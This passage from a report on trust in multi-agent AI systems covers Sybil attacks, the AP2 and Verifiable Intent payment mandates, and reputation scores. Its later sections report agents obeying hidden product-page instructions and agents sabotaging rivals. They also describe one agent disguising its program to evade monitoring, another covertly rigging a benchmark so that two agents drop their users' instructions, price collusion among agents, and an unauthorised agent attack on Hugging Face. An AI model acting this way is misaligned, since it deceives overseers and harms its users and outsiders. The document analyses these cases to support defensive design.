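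Charging for identities makes an attack more expensive but still possible. Some blockchains instead give members votes in proportion to the money they lock up. Splitting $1,000 among four identities then gains no extra votes, but an attacker who holds more than a third of the locked money can still exceed the Byzantine limit.

The alternative is an authority that gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no way to ensure this, and that in practice someone has to check applicants by hand or in person. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. *Binding Agent ID* requires each agent's identity to be linked to a verified legal entity, which makes new identities costly and gives the group someone to hold responsible. One company could still register several agents, so a group worried about this should count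 votes by owner.

Registration checks also can't stop an attacker from taking over agents that other people registered honestly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as another form of Sybil attack, because one party controls many agents.

Some systems look for suspicious voting. In *Fortytwo* (2025), language models rank one another's answers. If one member places another in the top half much more often than chance would predict (about 55% of the time in a group of 11), the software gives its support less weight. This rule can penalise honest agents for accurate rankings, because a good judge will also rank a good member highly most of the time. Careful attackers can also evade it by keeping their mutual support just below the threshold.

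Even perfect identity checks wouldn't make the agents' votes independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compares agents that share evidence to false identities, because seven properly registered agents that all rely on one log provide only one log's worth of evidence.

### Google's payment mandates

The payments industry has developed some of the most detailed systems for proving who authorised an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

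Suppose the backup's owner asks agent 4 to buy a drive for a second copy, for at most $200 from either of two shops, and then goes offline. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase has six steps:

1. Agent 4 drafts two "open" mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. They contain the owner's limits and agent 4's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. A trusted screen, which can't be run by a language model, shows the mandates to the owner for approval. The signature comes from the owner's credential or from an agent provider that the other parties trust.
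3. Agent 4 finds a drive for $199, and the shop signs a record of the item and price.
4. Agent 4 signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Both contain a digest of the shop's record, so nobody can use them for a different purchase.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment mandates and releases a credential. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this purchase.
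6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the owner is present, they approve the final purchase directly and the open mandates are unnecessary.

If agent 4 tried to spend $240, the credential provider would reject the payment. Agent 4 couldn't persuade it to make an exception, because AP2 requires deterministic code to do the checking, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

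AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines limits on the recipient, the card or account, the payment service, the amount, the date, the number and frequency of payments, and the total budget. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* page adds limits on the shops and items.

A limit works only if everyone interprets it the same way, but the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. A fuller example on the same page uses 20000 for $200. If one program read 100.50 as dollars and another read it as cents, the limits they enforced would differ by a factor of 100.

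Enforcing a budget also requires a record of earlier purchases. Suppose the limit is $300 a month and agent 4 makes two $200 purchases at almost the same time. If two services each check one purchase, each may find the budget unused and approve. Either one service must keep the total, or the services must agree on the order of the purchases, which is again the consensus problem.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a possible solution. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, published a draft of a voluntary framework on September 1, 2026. The framework covers shared services that would track a user's instructions across several purchases.

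AP2 also limits what each party learns. The shop receives the checkout mandate, while the credential provider and payment processor receive the payment mandate, which identifies the checkout only by its digest. The shop's signature must contain fresh randomness so nobody can identify the items by making a table of likely purchases and their digests. The agent can also hide parts of an open mandate. It might reveal that the chosen shop is on the owner's list without naming the other shop.

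### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026, after developing it with Google. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, describes it as complementary to AP2. AP2 defines how users give consent and how the parties share it, and Verifiable Intent supplies evidence that others can use to verify that consent. Verifiable Intent also works with other payment protocols.

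Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, uses three layers of signatures when the user is away:

| Signed by | Main contents | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | User's identity, last four digits of the card, public key of the user's device | About a year |
| User's device | Limits on the purchase, agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent | Final payment details for the card network, final checkout details for the shop | About 5 minutes |

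Each layer contains the key needed to check the next. The card network uses the credential provider's public key to verify the first layer, which contains the user's key. It then uses the user's key to verify the second layer, which contains the agent's key. If the user is present, their device signs the final purchase, and the agent only forwards the signature, which is valid for about 15 minutes.

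The agent's two final records, one for the network and one for the shop, must contain the same digest of the checkout, which ties the payment to the purchase. The records expire quickly, so a copied one is soon useless, but someone who steals the agent's key could make new purchases within the user's limits until the second layer expires.

Software can't enforce every part of a user's instructions. In one of Mastercard's examples, the user asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can check the amount, the recipient and the shop at the time of payment, but the specification treats product names, brands, colours and sizes as descriptive information, so an agent that buys a child's racket for an adult could pass the checks on shop and price.

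Both specifications are also hard to apply directly to the backup because their limits concern purchases. They have no standard way to express "delete this backup only if another copy restores correctly". An Internet-Draft from May 2026 proposes adding limits that depend on the state of the agent's environment.

AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later. This is a serious gap for teams because a leader may pass the owner's instructions to several workers. According to another Internet-Draft hosted by the IETF, dated June 2026, the owner's limits can weaken or change at each step. The owner might write "delete the backup after the restore test passes", the leader might shorten this to "delete it after the restore test", and a worker might then delete the backup after a failed test. Attaching the owner's signed limits to every instruction would let the storage system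 check the original.

### How far adoption has gone

These systems are still little used. Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop them, while another group works on how agents identify themselves to online services. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed AP2's security in August in *Beyond the Mandate*. There was no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

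The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee in a live transaction using Verifiable Intent. Antom, a payments company, also completed a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within limits a business had set. The pilot used Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard launched in June 2026.

Mastercard's wider Agent Pay system has progressed further. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* names Shopify's Shop Pay as one of the first large deployments. Even so, Mastercard's chief executive described the market as in its "early days", with volumes growing every week but not yet significant.

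### Authorisation and private aims

The "intent" in Verifiable Intent is the user's. The signatures record what the user authorised and show whether the purchase stayed within the limits that software can check. They don't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

Suppose both permitted shops sell a suitable drive, one for $120 and the other for $199. Agent 4 buys the $199 drive because a product page contained hidden instructions to prefer it. The owner approved both shops and the $200 limit, so every signature is valid. The result would look the same if agent 4 had a secret preference for that shop or had compared the prices badly.

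Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, introduces Verifiable Intent by asking how people can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked. According to the specification, however, Verifiable Intent provides evidence only that the agent acted within the scope the user delegated. Buying the $199 drive is within that scope, even though the owner would have preferred the cheaper one.

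Aviv and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AP2. They identified 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. Attackers may not need to forge a signature if they can influence what an agent reads before it signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found the same weakness in an earlier version of AP2, where mandates protected the transaction but not the reasoning that led to it.

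According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent that will buy something in the user's absence must first state what it thinks the user wants, and the user must confirm it. A shop that finds the request unclear can make the user return and confirm the purchase. These steps help when an honest agent has misunderstood, but a dishonest agent can state the instructions perfectly and then follow them badly.

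### Making a plan checkable

A group can't inspect an agent's aims directly, but it can ask for a plan specific enough to check. "I will handle the backup responsibly" is too vague, but the group can check "I will not send a delete command for backup 12 before 5 p.m. on Friday" against the storage system's log, provided that the log is complete.

Agent 4 signs the plan and publishes it before acting. If it needs to keep the plan secret at first, it can publish a sealed commitment, as in the leadership lotteries, and reveal the plan later. Either way, agent 4 can still break its promise, but it can't pretend that it promised something else.

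A deposit gives it a reason not to. Agent 4's owner places money with a third party and loses it if the log shows that agent 4 broke the commitment. If breaking the promise would gain the owner G, and the group would detect and prove it with probability p, the deposit D must satisfy

p × D > G.

If cheating would gain $1,000 and has an 80% chance of being detected, the deposit must exceed $1,250. If the chance is only 10%, it must exceed $10,000. The deposit deters an owner who cares about the money and can control the agent. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and forfeiting it won't bring back the company's only intact copy.

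Deposits deter Sybil attacks only if the group can prove misconduct. If each identity requires a $500 deposit, four false identities tie up $2,000, but an attacker who gets the money back after a week loses only about $2 in interest at 5% a year. Two conflicting votes signed by the same agent are clear proof of misconduct, but a dishonest "delete" vote usually isn't, because the agent can claim that it misread the log.

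For irreversible actions, it is safer for the system to refuse anything outside the mandate. The storage system could require the owner's signature as a check separate from the vote, like the gate in Semantic Quorum Assurance. No one would then have to predict whether the agents would keep their promises. This rule can't prevent harm within the mandate, so the owner should keep the permission narrow, for example by naming one backup and setting a short deadline.

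### Agreement without authorisation

Agents can also have valid instructions that conflict. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of the same model worked on one piece of software. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

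With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. Some disguised what they were running. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. The disguise would fool a check that relies on a program's description of itself, but not one based on attestation.

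Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or the conflict continued until time ran out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some runs, though, the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents locked out their rivals before making peace.

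Many of the truces were good outcomes. The agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. But the category covers any settlement that all three agents accepted, so 98% isn't the share of runs that served the users well.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter by measuring how fast the software ran in each language and letting the winner take over. In one example, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

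This outcome met the usual standards of consensus because all three agents accepted the same decision, one of them had proposed it, and the other two kept to the agreement. But two users had asked for something else, and their agents had no permission to give that up. A signature from each user would have proved that each agent had a genuine instruction, but not which instruction should win. Whoever was in charge of the software had the authority to decide that.

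Agents can also agree at the expense of people outside the group. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Checking each seller's mandate might not reveal this coordination, because every price could be within the seller's authority.

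Agents have also coordinated this way outside planned experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026).

A team can reduce the risk of unauthorised bargains by treating any agreement between agents with different users as a proposal. In the software experiment, the agents could have stopped work, saved all three versions and sent the test results to the users. The system holding the software would then accept a final version only if the person entitled to choose it had signed it.

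## Using past behaviour as evidence of trustworthiness

A signed mandate shows what an agent is allowed to do, but not how well or how honestly it will do it. The agent's past behaviour is some evidence of both. Many systems therefore record how agents behave and use this to give each one a reputation score, which can determine how much an agent's vote counts, whether it may lead and whether it may join.

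### Turning a record into a score

A simple formula for this is the beta rule. If an agent has g good acts and b bad ones on its record, its score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

The rule assumes that each of an agent's acts is good with the same fixed probability, and that every value of that probability is equally likely before any evidence. The score is then the chance that the agent's next act will be good. A new agent scores 1/2, and one good act raises this to 2/3. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a reputation system of this kind. Work on marketplaces of language-model agents still cites it, for example *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026).

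Suppose agent 4 has done 98 small jobs well and none badly, so it scores 99/100 = 0.99. If it then deletes the company's only intact backup, its score falls to 99/101 = 0.98, which is still higher than that of an agent with 40 good acts and no bad ones.

The formula counts every act equally, so the designer has to weight each act by its stakes. If each small job was worth $1 and the backup $1,000, counting dollars instead of acts gives a score of 99/1,100 = 0.09. But this lowers the score only after the damage is done. Keeping a separate score for each level of risk would have helped earlier, because agent 4 had never handled an irreversible deletion and would have scored 0.5 for that kind of job, the same as an agent with no history.

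Scores should also give recent acts more weight, since agents change. One method multiplies the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new act. Agent 4's 98 good acts then count as about ten, for a score of 0.92. Five bad acts in a row would lower this to 0.58, compared with 0.94 if old acts kept their full weight. The drawback is that bad acts lose weight too, so after one bad act and 20 good ones, the agent would be back at 0.91.

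### What a score can decide

If an agent's score is the chance that it votes correctly, the logarithmic weight for independent votes becomes ln((g + 1)/(b + 1)). This formula gives Agent 4's vote a weight of 4.6 before it deleted the backup and 3.9 afterwards, and it gives a newcomer's vote a weight of zero. But doing small jobs well is weak evidence of voting well, so the record should consist of earlier votes that someone later checked for correctness.

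Weighting votes also changes how many Byzantine members a group can tolerate. Suppose two members of a group of seven are Byzantine and have 98 good acts each, while the other five have six each. The two then hold almost half of the total weight, well above the one-third limit. An attacker can therefore gain influence by building up a good record, without adding members.

### Weighing ratings by who gave them

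An agent's record may be inaccurate, because in practice it often consists of ratings from other agents, which may lie. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents an algorithm for file-sharing networks in which some members send out fake files. EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from members that have high scores themselves.

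Each member counts its good dealings with every other member, subtracts the bad ones and treats negative results as zero. It then divides these numbers by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. If cᵢⱼ is the share that member i gives to member j, member j's score is

tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + apⱼ.

The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for members that the designers trusted from the start, and pⱼ is member j's share of it. A member that would otherwise trust nobody gives all its trust to these members. Because each score depends on the others, software repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

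Suppose there are three agents, a is 0.2, and the designers trust agent 1. Agent 1 gives 75% of its trust to agent 2 and 25% to agent 3. Agent 2 trusts only agent 1, and agent 3 trusts only agent 2. The first row of the table gives their scores. In the other rows, agents 2 and 3 are hostile and praise only each other.

| Situation | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
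| Agents 2 and 3 are hostile, but agent 1 still trusts them | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Agent 1 has had only bad dealings with both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the designers trusted agent 2 instead | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

A pair of hostile agents loses its influence only if the designers initially trusted the right agent and that agent has stopped trusting the pair. Kamvar and colleagues warn that members trusted from the start must not belong to a hostile group, and suggest choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers.

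In simulations of EigenTrust, hostile members that praised one another made up 40% of the network. About 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it, and honest members' mistakes caused roughly half of the fake downloads that remained. The simulations assumed that the scores were correct. In the full design, several members calculate each score and settle differences by majority vote, so a hostile group of more than 40% could corrupt the result.

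Kamvar and colleagues also found that always choosing the highest-scoring member can concentrate work on one member. When 20 honest members chose download sources this way, one ended up handling almost every request it could answer, and it was a different one in each run. Small early advantages grew because a popular member collected more good ratings. When members instead chose sources with probability proportional to their scores, the busiest handled only 8% of requests. A group of agents could choose its leaders the same way, so that a good record improves an agent's chances without making it the permanent leader.

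### Robots that pay to report

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) made robots pay for the right to influence their group. Up to 24 small wheeled robots drove at random over black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage that were white, which was 25%. In the main experiments, the Byzantine robots always reported 0%.

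The robots shared a blockchain, a ledger that each robot kept a copy of, and a program on it managed their tokens. A robot had to stake 40 tokens to submit an estimate. The program averaged the first set of estimates, then rejected later ones that were too far from the current average. Robots whose estimates were accepted got their stakes back and split the rejected robots' stakes equally. For example, if three of 16 robots were rejected, they lost 120 tokens in total and the other 13 gained about nine each. Every robot also received a basic income, but the payments became rarer over time, so a robot whose estimates kept being rejected could soon hardly afford to submit more.

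With nine Byzantine robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of all the reports would have been wrong by about nine points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below three points.

The 2023 paper states that the program accepted estimates within 20 points of the average. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, gives the limit as 10 points, which fits the results better. With nine of 24 robots reporting 0%, the first average would be about 15.6%, so a 20-point limit would have accepted their reports, while a 10-point limit would have rejected them and kept honest reports of 25%. By the same arithmetic, honest robots would start to fail the 10-point test once 40% of the swarm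 reported 0%, but the largest share in the experiment was 37.5%.

Zakir and colleagues confirmed that the scheme fails if half the swarm is Byzantine at the start. The average then settled too low, and honest robots that joined later couldn't correct it because the program rejected their estimates. Byzantine robots with a cleverer strategy sent estimates nine points below the current average, which passed the test and gradually pulled the average down. The scheme can also penalise honest robots. In one of the 2023 runs, two sent inaccurate estimates early on, before they had measured much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the rest.

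The 2026 design lets robots join during the task and vote to remove others. Each robot uses its own test for bad behaviour to decide which robots to list, and the shared program removes any robot on at least half of the submitted lists. A newcomer must contribute a minimum number of valid estimates before it can vote.

In one simulated attack on a healthy swarm of 12, two Byzantine robots joined for every robot removed, in addition to scheduled arrivals. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they voted out the honest robots, and the Byzantine share reached 100%. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the Byzantine share peaked at 80%, but most of the Byzantine robots couldn't vote yet. The share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no new Byzantine robots joined. Even with the longer wait, the swarm removed some honest robots by mistake in another experiment,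 where about half of the newcomers were honest. This happened partly because the white tiles were clustered and honest robots' measurements varied widely.

### Public registries for agents

Agents from different companies usually have no shared history. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for three public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains:

- the identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a description of it;
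- the reputation registry lets clients publish ratings;
- the validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, such as a second run by a validator that has money at stake.

The proposal matches the evidence to the risk. Clients' ratings may be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis needs stronger checks.

The standard went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its use there and on two other blockchains until May 13:

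| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as fake or coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if flagged ones go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
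| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

They found no working validation registry on any of the three, so the part meant for high-risk work was missing.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This test may catch some honest reviewers, for instance if an exchange or platform funded their accounts. Even without the test, almost all ratings lack evidence. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind agents there normally use.

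The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if software capped ratings at 100, the median agent would need only one more top rating to raise its average above 90. Replacing the average with a median would limit the effect of a few extreme ratings, but it would not help on Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of all ratings.

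The 2025 draft accepted feedback on an agent only from clients the agent had authorised when it took on their tasks. The deployed version lets anyone rate an agent except its owner or operator. The older rule would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, though an agent could still have authorised its own fake clients. So far there is little to steal, since the median agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70.

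### Whether language-model agents respond to reputation

A public record can also encourage good behaviour, if agents treat those with good records better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with six language models in four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each get two points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets three points and the other gets none. All the models consistently defected when they played once with no way to encourage cooperation.

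In the reputation version, agents met new partners each round and could see those partners' past interactions. They cooperated far less than agents who played repeatedly with the same partner. Binding contracts and a mediator that could act for both players worked best. A group should therefore rely on reputation only where it can't make promises enforceable.

Records can also mislead when they leave out context. Suppose agent 4 refuses to cooperate with a known cheat. A list of its actions shows only that it refused, so other agents may punish it for behaving sensibly. The other agents need to see whom it was dealing with and what that agent had done before, which makes the record longer and harder to judge.

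### Discarded identities

An agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. The beta rule gives newcomers a score of 0.5, so any agent with more bad acts than good ones can raise its score this way.

EigenTrust removes this incentive by starting newcomers with a score of zero, but then nobody would choose them and they could never build a record. Kamvar and colleagues therefore gave 10% of requests to members with a score of zero. An attacker can flood this group with identities, using each to send one fake file and then discarding it. If 990 of 1,000 members in the group are fake, the ten honest newcomers together receive 0.1% of all requests.

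A registration fee makes an attack unprofitable if it is higher than what the attacker can gain from one identity, such as a $6 fee when the gain is $5. An honest newcomer pays the fee only once, so over 600 jobs it comes to a cent per job. Requiring a verified legal identity also works, but it keeps out newcomers that can't easily provide one.

### Mutual praise

Agents can raise their scores by praising each other. Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a verifiable payment or task. This stops free praise, but two colluding agents can pay each other the same dollar repeatedly and lose only the transaction fees. The requirement also prevents honest newcomers from earning a reputation through free work unless someone verifies that work.

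*AgentValve* (2026) limits the total trust that honest agents extend to a cluster of identities. Adding fake members to the cluster, or having them praise each other more, can't raise that limit. But an honest newcomer known only to other newcomers is in the same position as a fake one, and needs an established agent to risk trusting it.

Hostile agents can also divide the work, with some behaving well and using their good scores to recommend the others. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, such a group had to supply about 400 real files to spread 5,000 fake ones. When every hostile member mixed real and fake files, the group had to supply more than 1,000 real files to spread the same number of fakes. Lowering an agent's score when those it recommended misbehave would make this strategy harder, but it would also make honest agents more reluctant to recommend newcomers.

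### Good conduct until the stakes are high

In the paper by Kamvar and colleagues, hostile members did the most damage when they sent real files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. The paper does not solve a more patient attack, in which a member sends 99 good files and then one with a virus. Under the beta rule, that member still scores 0.98 after sending the virus.

The robots' token economy handles late betrayal better because it tests every estimate the same way, no matter how many tokens the sender has. A robot with saved tokens can report more often, but its implausible reports are still rejected. This works only if software can check each act before the act does harm.

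The group can limit what an agent controls to less than the agent would lose by cheating. If a good record is worth $200 in future profits and the agent has left a $300 deposit, it should control less than $500, assuming the others would certainly catch it cheating. A newcomer without a deposit has to start with small jobs. If its limit starts at $1 and doubles after every ten good jobs, it needs 100 jobs to reach $1,024. An attacker can do those jobs too, so the limit should never rise faster than the value of the record.

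A good score for past behaviour could help an agent get the job of checking a company's only intact backup, but the agent should still need the owner's approval to delete that backup.

### When the record describes a different agent

An operator can replace the model behind an agent and keep the agent's name, key and score. The agent's record then describes a model that is no longer running. The same can happen when an agent is sold. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a transferable token, and its owner can change the description it points to, so someone could buy an agent with a good record and run a different one under the same ID.

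One remedy is to tie the record to a checksum of the model, instructions and tools, and to carry over only part of the record when any of these changes. If a tenth of agent 4's record survives, its 98 good acts count as 9.8 and its score is 0.92. One bad act would then reduce the score to 0.84, compared with 0.98 under the full record. Any choice of fraction is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how well a record predicts behaviour after a model update.

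This penalises operators that update often, including those fixing security flaws, and some may delay a fix to protect their scores. It also gives a newcomer no credit for running a model that has worked well for others. Sharing one record among all copies of a model would give the newcomer that credit, but one operator's bad instructions could then lower the score of every copy.

The group can regularly give each agent test jobs with known answers, mixed in with real work so that the agent can't easily tell them apart. This can help catch changes that a checksum misses, such as those on a model provider's servers. Newcomers can take the same tests before they join, which gives them a first record without putting anything valuable at risk. However, someone has to pay for the tests and keep the answers secret.
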